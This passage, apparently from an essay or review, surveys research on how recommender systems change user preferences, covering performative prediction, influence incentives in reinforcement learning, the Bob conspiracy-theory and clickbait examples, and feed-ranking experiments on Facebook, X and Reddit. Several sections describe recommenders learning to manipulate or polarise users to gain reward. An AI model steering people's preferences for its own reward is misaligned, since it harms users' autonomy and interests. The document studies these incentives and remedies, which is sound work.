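Kalimeris and colleagues prove that such a loop can reach equilibrium only if *u* is all zeros, which describes a user with no preferences, and that even this equilibrium is unstable. If *u* starts anywhere else and the items are varied enough, *u* grows in every round. In the simulations, the predicted chances of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items similar to those the system had favoured at the start.

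Two settings affect how quickly this happens. Users who drift more develop extreme preferences faster. A system that favours high scores more strongly narrows its recommendations sooner, like the bolder rule in the makeover example.

The makeover loop can settle at a mild preference, but this one never does, because the model defines drift so that a user's true liking always lies slightly beyond the current prediction. Each prediction is therefore an underestimate, and the system keeps correcting in the same direction. Without drift, the predictions would be right on average and nothing would change. The proof shows what happens if people's tastes work this way, but the paper offers little evidence that they do.

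Kalimeris and colleagues also tested remedies. In simulations with two kinds of content, they removed most items of the problematic kind. Users who were already inclined towards it still saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of all items, because milder items of the other kind led them towards it. Slowing down the updates to *u* worked better, because the feed stayed varied for longer.

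Changing the updates wasn't feasible on the real Facebook, so the researchers tested a simpler remedy there. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos recommended over a week contained borderline nudity that broke no rules. For half of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks with 37,000 people in each group. The treated users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

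The remedy therefore seems not to have reduced engagement on the platform. But the test measured what people saw and did rather than what they wanted, so it can't be used to confirm that the feed had amplified their preferences.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model that a company deploys:

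PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, and Z is one record of a person and what they did. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's prediction was for that record. D(θ) is the distribution of records that using the model produces, so a different θ leads people to behave differently. PR(θ), the performative risk, is the model's average error after deployment.

A model is performatively stable if it predicts at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

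Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also work for videos. Suppose a group of viewers would watch a makeover video 65% of the time if predictions had no influence on them. In reality, raising the prediction leads the service to promote the video more. For every 10 percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the chance of watching rises by 2.5 points. (A second group leans equally far the other way, and everything is mirrored for them.)

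| Predicted chance of watching | Actual chance after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| 70% (stable) | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.205 |

A service that starts with a prediction of 65% finds that 68.75% watch. It retrains the model to predict 68.75%, finds that 69.7% watch, and soon reaches 70%, where prediction and behaviour match. Yet a model that predicts 80% has a lower average error, even though only 72.5% then watch, because the higher prediction makes viewers' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to this error, not to whether the viewers are better off.

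Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Kalimeris and colleagues note that matrix factorisation systems don't meet the framework's requirements, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Even a stable model can perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the stable model's error exceeds the optimal model's by an arbitrarily large amount, and one in which retraining leads to the model with the highest error of any model.

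### Learning users or making them predictable

Ordinary retraining would never choose the 80% model. On the data from the stable model, where 70% of the group watch, predicting 80% gives an average error of 0.220, which is worse than 0.210. The error falls to 0.205 only after the service deploys the model and the viewers respond:

error after deployment = error on current data + change caused by deployment

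0.205 = 0.220 − 0.015

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this split to distinguish two ways a platform can improve its predictions. It can learn its users' behaviour better, which lowers the first term, or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which lowers the second. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives examples of steering, including recommending addictive videos and rewarding creators for making videos that resemble their earlier ones.

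To find a model that steers people, a platform needs to know how they would respond to it. It can estimate their responses or measure them in randomised tests with real users. A platform that keeps whichever version does best in these tests could therefore end up steering people without anyone planning it.

How much a platform can gain from steering depends on what Hardt and colleagues call its performative power:

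P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

An action *f* might be a new ranking. Here z(u) is what a user does now, such as how long they watch a certain kind of video, z_f(u) is what they would do under the new ranking, and dist measures how far apart the two are. Performative power is the average change in behaviour that the platform could cause with its most influential action. If this power is zero, the platform can improve its predictions only by learning.

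In the paper's theoretical part, a monopoly has the most power, and the ability to personalise increases that power. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms with interchangeable services are enough to bring it to zero. These results concern people who deliberately adapt to a prediction, as creators do when they change their videos to rank higher, so the results apply less directly to viewers' tastes. Interchangeable services are also rare in practice, since a rival feed usually lacks a user's friends and history.

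This power is easier to measure on a real service than the definition suggests, because it is at least as large as the effect of any single action. Hardt and colleagues took an estimate from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015; a different Narayanan from the computer scientist). Moving an advert from the second position to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% over the baseline. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this more directly, using a browser extension to run a randomised experiment on how position affects clicks in online search.

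The position of a result is a good test of a platform's power over clicks, and competition authorities care about it because search engines and shops can favour their own products by ranking them higher. But clicking on the top result may not change what a person wants. To measure a platform's power over what people want, researchers would have to follow them for longer and observe what they choose when the platform isn't ranking their options.

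### Why accuracy doesn't reveal where a want came from

In the makeover example, the same user can end up with a strong apparent preference for either makeovers or guides, and the model's prediction is correct in either case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the result it causes. There may be several such forecasts, and the one that comes true may differ from what would have happened without a forecast.

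More data of the same kind won't expose the problem. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that a stable model produces can't refute the claim that it is the best model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. (Kalimeris and colleagues use the same term for preferences that keep growing more extreme, which can't happen once a loop has settled.)

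According to Ashton and Franklin, a recommender's predictions can improve for three reasons that are hard to tell apart. The system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught users to behave in ways that suit its objective. An accurate prediction doesn't show that the system created the want. For example, someone who clicks on half of all kitchen makeover videos may have loved kitchens for years.

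To separate these explanations, a platform needs to know how similar people respond to different predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research showing that a platform can learn this if it records each prediction along with the outcome and varies some predictions at random. Without such variation, people with the same history may always get the same prediction, and the platform can't tell from its log what they would have done with another one. The video service could give some randomly chosen users a feed with 30% makeovers and others a feed with 70%. If the groups then clicked on makeovers at different rates, the service would know that its feed had caused part of the preference it had been predicting.

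## When is a system rewarded for changing its users?

In the makeover example, the change in the user's taste was a side effect that brought in more clicks. A system that counts future clicks can score higher by causing such a change, even if it loses some clicks at first.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so users who have them generate more reward.
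2. What a system shows people affects what they prefer.
3. The system maximises its total reward over many steps.

If all three are true, moving users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy may increase the system's total reward. Whether it does depends on how much reward the system loses while shifting them and how long it has to benefit afterwards.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons for the first premise. A platform may have more content for some tastes than others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The experiments with displayed ratings provide some support for the second premise, but they measured only immediate reactions.

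The third premise describes a design choice that engineers usually implement with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most total reward. A number called the discount factor sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the system is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. At 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

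The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike connected it to a more general phenomenon, "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a learning system changes the data it later encounters. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) that a recommender can do this by changing its current users or by attracting more users who are easy to recommend for. Engagement can therefore rise even if nobody's tastes have changed.

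Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people's preferences or opinions to get more reward later. They describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other recognised some friends in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The students' interests affect their later clicks but don't appear in the records, and the articles they read can change those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the recorded data would easily remove this link between articles, interests and later clicks.

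Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a small political news feed. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their polarised views then succeeded more reliably. The algorithm found this strategy without anyone describing it. But the researchers designed the simulated users, so we can't infer from this result how easily a feed could polarise real people.

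### A decision process with a changing user

Reinforcement learning usually treats its task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. A single, fixed reward function determines the reward for each action in each state. This assumption suits a board game better than a person, whose preferences can change.

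Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change. (Micah Carroll is the first author of this paper as well as the 2022 one.) Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

*S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the user can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the user judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. *T* gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. The model represents influence through *T*, because the action can affect the user's next cognitive state.

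Once the user can change, "maximise the user's reward" is ambiguous. The user before the change and the user after it may judge the same action differently. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks resolves this by default, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

*H* is the horizon. This total is one of the paper's eight candidate objectives and, according to Carroll and colleagues, the one that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use.

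An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it changes how the user develops, compared with how they would have developed without the system. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) In symbols, every optimal policy π* must satisfy:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and each side is the probability distribution over the user's successive cognitive states. If even one optimal policy gives the same distribution as doing nothing, the objective creates no influence incentive, because the system could use that policy without losing any reward.

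The definition doesn't require the system to gain from the change. A recommender rewarded only for variety would introduce some people to jazz, and some of them would come to like it, but their new taste wouldn't raise the recommender's score. Earlier research on incentives generally excluded such side effects, but Carroll and colleagues include them because they may be harmful. The argument from easy preferences concerns the narrower case in which the change itself raises the score.

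The comparison with doing nothing is also harder for a real feed than in the formula, because a feed has to show something.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

The 2024 paper's main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer from the next step on. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob's reward depends on what he believes at the time:

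| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

The system therefore loses 100 the first time it shows Bob a theory and gains 100 each time after that. If it does nothing throughout, it gains 10 per step.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
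|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays once the horizon exceeds two steps. From then on, the best policy begins with an action that Bob strongly objects to. (One table in the paper's appendix lists the example as paying at every horizon, but this conflicts with the main text and with these values.)

A one-step horizon protects Bob only while he keeps his original views. If a friend has already converted him, showing him theories earns an immediate reward of 100, while doing nothing loses 100. A system with that horizon would then keep showing them, and Bob would never return to his earlier views.

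One objection is that the totals add −100 from one Bob to 100 from another, as though both measured reward on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are contested. They also consider letting the original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is long, so that influencing him never gives the higher total. But the converted Bob could then raise his own rewards in response, and the escalation would never end. A platform that adds up clicks makes this comparison anyway, because a click counts the same whichever Bob makes it.

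The values in the table come from a second example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. A fitness assistant nudges Diana to work out. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired, but wants them once the exercise has given her energy. The incentive to influence her is exactly as strong as the incentive to influence Bob, though many people would welcome the result. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to examine a system more closely, but it doesn't show that the system is harmful.

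### Why waiting longer makes influence pay

Bob's case depends on particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users with two possible cognitive states, an original θ and a new θ′. In this setting nothing happens at random, a particular action changes the user from θ to θ′, and the user can't change back. The theorem compares average rewards per step over an endless future:

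r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × (total reward over h steps under policy π, starting from s and θ)

Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that leaves the user unchanged. The theorem then says that if the horizon *H* is long enough, the objective creates an influence incentive.

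If the changed user can generate more reward per step than the original user ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing the user. In outline, the proof is that reaching the point of influence takes a limited number of steps, so the system loses only a limited amount of reward on the way. Afterwards, the influencing policy gains on average more than ε per step over leaving the user unchanged, and the accumulated gain eventually exceeds the loss.

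The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back. If his conversion were permanent, the system would receive a reward of 100 per step while he was a believer, compared with at most 10 while he held his original views. Over *H* steps, always showing him theories would yield 90*H* − 200 more reward than doing nothing. A stronger initial objection would only delay the point at which showing him theories yields more in total. If Bob's first reaction were −10,000 instead of −100, that point would come at the 113th step instead of the third.

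This result is a formal version of the first premise. The theorem doesn't apply if both versions of the user are equally easy to satisfy. It also concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find. Training may end first, or the system may never try the sequence of actions that would change the user.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

Making systems myopic, the easy remedy that the theorem suggests, would not remove the incentive for kinds of influence that bring immediate reward. The 2024 paper gives clickbait as an example, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows the problem.

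Suppose a video service gets 10 clicks a week from a user who trusts its thumbnails. If it switches to misleading thumbnails, it gets 14 clicks in the first week, but after that the user clicks only five times a week, whatever the service shows. Misleading thumbnails therefore get more clicks over one week (14 against 10), but fewer over two weeks (19 against 20) and far fewer over ten (59 against 100). A system that maximises clicks over one week would use them and lose the user's trust, while a system that maximises clicks over two weeks or more would not.

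According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They cite a 2019 talk by M. Chen, who reported a successful test of the idea that clickbait reduces long-term engagement.

A service that plans over a long but fixed period still has an incentive to mislead users at the end of it. If it counts only the next ten weeks, its best plan is to use honest thumbnails for nine weeks and misleading ones in the tenth, because the effects of lost trust would fall outside the period it counts. The service can avoid this by making a new ten-week plan every week, so that it carries out only the first week of each plan, when the thumbnails are honest.

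A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives the system time to recover early losses, and brings later harm into the calculation. An example from the paper's appendix shows all three effects. Leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that.

| Horizon (steps) | Total without influence | Total with influence | Situation |
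|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Too short to change the user |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence still doesn't pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence no longer pays |

To avoid this particular influence, an engineer could choose a horizon of five steps or fewer, or of 16 or more. But a real platform can influence its users in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a service that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which gives the system enough time to learn how to make its videos addictive. Some services may have no horizon that rules out every harmful influence.

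A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Krueger and colleagues studied shifts of this kind in population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and keeps the most successful ones. Something similar could happen on a platform that develops several myopic rankings and keeps the one with the best retention after six months. None of the models plans ahead, but the selection rewards any effect on people over those six months that kept them on the platform. Long tests are still valuable, since short ones favoured worse feeds at Facebook and YouTube, but they reward more than one way of keeping users.

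### A simulated feed

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested the incentive on simulated users. They represented each user's preference and each type of content as a direction, like a compass bearing. Engagement was 1 when a user picked content pointing the same way as their preference and −1 when they picked content pointing the opposite way.

The simulated users started with preferences around 130°. At each step, the recommender chose a mix of content, the user picked something from it, and the user's preference could then move. These shifts followed an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. Because the users also expected later feeds to resemble the current one, a recommender could move their preferences by repeatedly showing content from one part of the circle.

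Users with preferences near 270° chose less randomly than other users, so they more often picked content that matched their preference. This made 270° the easiest preference to satisfy. One recommender was trained with a discount factor of 0, which counts only immediate reward, and another with 0.99, which also counts future reward. Both moved users towards 270°, but the second did so much more strongly.

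The researchers first compared these changes with the users' initial preferences. Because people also change without a recommender, they used a second standard, "natural preference shifts", which are the preferences the same users would have developed if a recommender had shown them random content. This is only a rough substitute for having no recommender. The ideal comparison would be with someone who could see all the content and fully control how their tastes developed, but no such person exists.

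The researchers also trained versions of both recommenders with a penalty for moving people away from these two standards. With their choice of distance measure and equal weights, the penalised objective adds up three scores for each item the user picks:

engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

An item gets the highest total if the user likes it now, would have liked it at the start, and would have liked it after a natural shift. The totals below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

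| How the chosen items score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But judged by the users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had almost no net value, which a platform that measured only engagement would not detect.

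The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's score, judged by users' initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers had trained it on this standard, so the improvement is less surprising than the drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Few platforms would agree with Carroll and colleagues that this is only slightly lower engagement, since most feed experiments change engagement by fractions of a percent.

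Surprisingly, the penalty increased the myopic recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen because a myopic system maximises engagement at each step separately, so a different rule may by chance produce a higher total. Carroll and colleagues describe the myopic recommender's behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

The simulation's designers state that they built the environment to reward manipulation. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can have large effects under favourable conditions and that a penalty can counteract it. It can't show how often such conditions occur in a real feed, or how strong the effects would be there.

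### Estimating preferences from clicks

The researchers could read the simulated users' preferences directly, but a platform can observe only what people click on. They therefore trained a second model to infer preferences from behaviour and predict how a new recommender would change them. They trained it on 7,500 simulated interaction histories of ten steps each and used another 2,500 to check the results.

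They then trained a penalised long-horizon recommender entirely on this model's predictions. When tested on the simulated users, it scored 5.48 by their current preferences, 5.61 by their initial ones and 4.43 by their natural ones, almost as well as the version trained directly on those users. A platform might therefore be able to train a safer recommender without first experimenting on people.

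The model was less reliable at estimating how bad the worst recommender was. It gave the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table a score of 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, which is enough to choose between them but not to judge whether either is acceptable.

The model also had two advantages that a real platform might lack. The researchers gave it the rule by which preferences lead to choices, although it still performed fairly well in a separate test with a somewhat inaccurate rule. And in half of the histories, the recommender had shown an even mix of content 80% of the time, much like the random recommender whose effects the model had to predict. A platform with logs only from engagement-ranked feeds would have far less evidence of what people come to like when nobody ranks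 content for them.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a different remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A recommendation can increase a system's reward either by getting a click or by changing the user's preferences so that they click more later. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. During training, designers calculate rewards as though the user's preferences had developed without the system's influence.

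In Bob's case, the calculation would treat him as keeping his original views throughout. Every conspiracy theory would then count as −100, so showing them for three steps would give −300, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Converting Bob would score worse than doing nothing however many steps the system plans for. This method removes the gain from influence from the calculation, so it doesn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain.

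But a system that gets no credit for changing people is also not penalised for changing them for the worse. In the thumbnail example, the calculation would treat the user's trust as intact, so misleading thumbnails would appear to bring in 14 clicks every week, and honest ones only 10. Carroll and colleagues count this objective among those based on natural preference shifts, and they reach the same conclusion about the whole group. In their clickbait example, the best policy under these objectives is always to show clickbait. Designers could let the calculation include changes in trust but not changes in taste, though the two are difficult to separate when both appear in the data only as clicks.

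The objective also gives no credit for good influence. A music service could introduce someone to jazz and give them years of enjoyment, but the objective would score every later jazz recommendation by the tastes they would have had otherwise. That drawback may be acceptable for a news feed, but the objective makes little sense for a tutor or a therapy app, because people use those to change themselves.

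Removing the reward for influence also doesn't remove the influence, as the makeover loop showed. Farquhar and colleagues use "stability" for the assumption that such side effects are fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues cite their own simulated recommender as evidence that this assumption fails in many real settings.

### How far ahead do deployed feeds look?

The argument applies most directly to systems with long horizons. X's published formula appears to be myopic. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described myopic recommenders as the traditional kind, but reported growing interest in training for long-term engagement. They cited work at YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved performance in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook has begun using reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper cites later examples, including work by Cai and colleagues (2023) on user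 retention in a very large short-video service.

Reinforcement learning can have a short horizon, since engineers can set the discount factor as low as 0. A retention objective is better evidence of a long horizon, because it rewards the system for something that happens after the session ends. Rewarding retention could be good for users, because it discourages clickbait. But it also leaves time for the system to get more reward by making people easier to please.

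In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders find harmful long-term strategies. Platforms' reports of higher engagement don't resolve this question, because engagement would rise whether optimising over a longer period helped a recommender serve people's existing tastes or change them.

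## How much have deployed feeds been shown to change people?

To test whether a feed changes the people who use it, researchers can alter it for a randomly chosen group and later compare them with users whose feed stayed the same. Since 2020, several teams have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, and on a website built to resemble YouTube.

A feed can change what people consume, such as how many kitchen makeovers they watch. It can change what they believe or feel, for example by persuading them that a new kitchen adds value to a home. It can also change what they want, so that they would look for makeovers even if no feed suggested any. The experiments found clear effects on consumption and small, inconsistent effects on beliefs and feelings, but hardly any measured wants.

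Most of the experiments are about politics, and many measure affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the opposing one. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of feed ranking. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), puts the number of volunteers at around 40,000. The time these users spent on Facebook fell by 20%, and their time on Instagram fell by 10%, although the news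 report gives a drop of about half.

Participants also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that the researchers nevertheless found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which they measured between two weeks and three months after the start. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations, so any average effect over that period was probably very small.

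*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that left Facebook's ranking in place but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other political side. The cut had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

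Both experiments took something away from people who had presumably used ranked feeds for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, giving a ranked feed to some people who had been using a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active users in the United States, asked which feed they already used, and paid each person to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one.

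Each result below is the difference, in standard deviations, between people whose feed changed and people who kept their existing feed. In the rows about opinions and accounts, a positive number means a shift in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
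| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

About 41% of users who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

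If the ranking affected people only while they used it, switching it off should have moved opinions about as far the other way. It didn't, although the sample for testing this was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain part of the difference. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists. People new to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and posts from accounts a person follows still appear in the chronological feed after the ranking is switched off.

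The researchers checked this by comparing chronological feeds that some participants had recorded. The feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological setting, so the algorithm had also influenced a feed that it didn't rank.

This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect at Meta. By the time they switched the ranking off, it may already have shaped whom people followed. But people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to a ranked one. On X they were older, better educated and more interested in news. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

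The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. These effects also reflect what one platform promoted in one summer. Party loyalty didn't change, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

### Moving hostile posts

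Replacing a ranking changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of only one kind of content.

The study's browser extension reordered X's "For You" feed each time a participant opened it, without help from X. A language model checked each political post for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days.

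The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports the results of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group.

| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts moved up (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
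| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with three to four years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. The margins of error are wide, though, and the true effect of moving hostile posts down could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. In the final survey, people who had seen fewer hostile posts didn't report significantly different emotions over the previous week, so these effects probably didn't last.

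Participants are unlikely to have changed their answers to please the researchers, since 74% hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. But they may have been unusually easy to influence. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the study took place in the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

The evidence on consumption is less clear. The preprint reported no significant effect on time spent or likes. According to The Decoder's report on the published version, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

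Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people, except those in a control group. The researchers tried five rankings. Two moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Another two replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

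Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties by 1.5 points. This is about the smallest effect that the Facebook experiments could have detected, so the positive result from 2024 and the null results from 2020 are both compatible with a feed having a very small average effect on how people feel about the other party.

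The new result is also not very secure. Only three of the study's ten main outcomes changed significantly, and with ten outcomes, one result at the conventional 5% level could easily be due to chance. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

People's use of the platforms changed very little. Active time on a computer fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so people might not choose a feed that makes them a little less hostile. The ranking that added news had one of the largest effects on polarisation, but also the largest negative effect on people's experience. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news may upset people, or that the changes pushed out posts that users valued.

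### Slanted video recommendations

Critics of YouTube have made two claims about its recommendations. One is that they trap people in a "filter bubble" of videos that share their views. The other is that they lead people down a "rabbit hole" of more and more extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both in four experiments with 8,883 people. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who wrote about hidden profiles.)

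The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants started with a video the researchers had chosen, then picked each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the viewing session, which lasted 23 minutes on average, and again straight after it.

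The slanted version changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals' choices and fell by 12 points among conservatives'. But random choices would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more videos from one side. The change in viewing therefore doesn't show that anyone's taste had changed.

Opinions barely moved. In one of the three experiments, the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and had an effect of 0.05 on moderates who had started with a conservative video. Almost all the other effects on opinions were too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

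Making the recommendations more one-sided didn't add much, even though 23 minutes of video could change people's minds about gun control or the minimum wage. The starting video affected moderates, with estimated effects two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could have detected.

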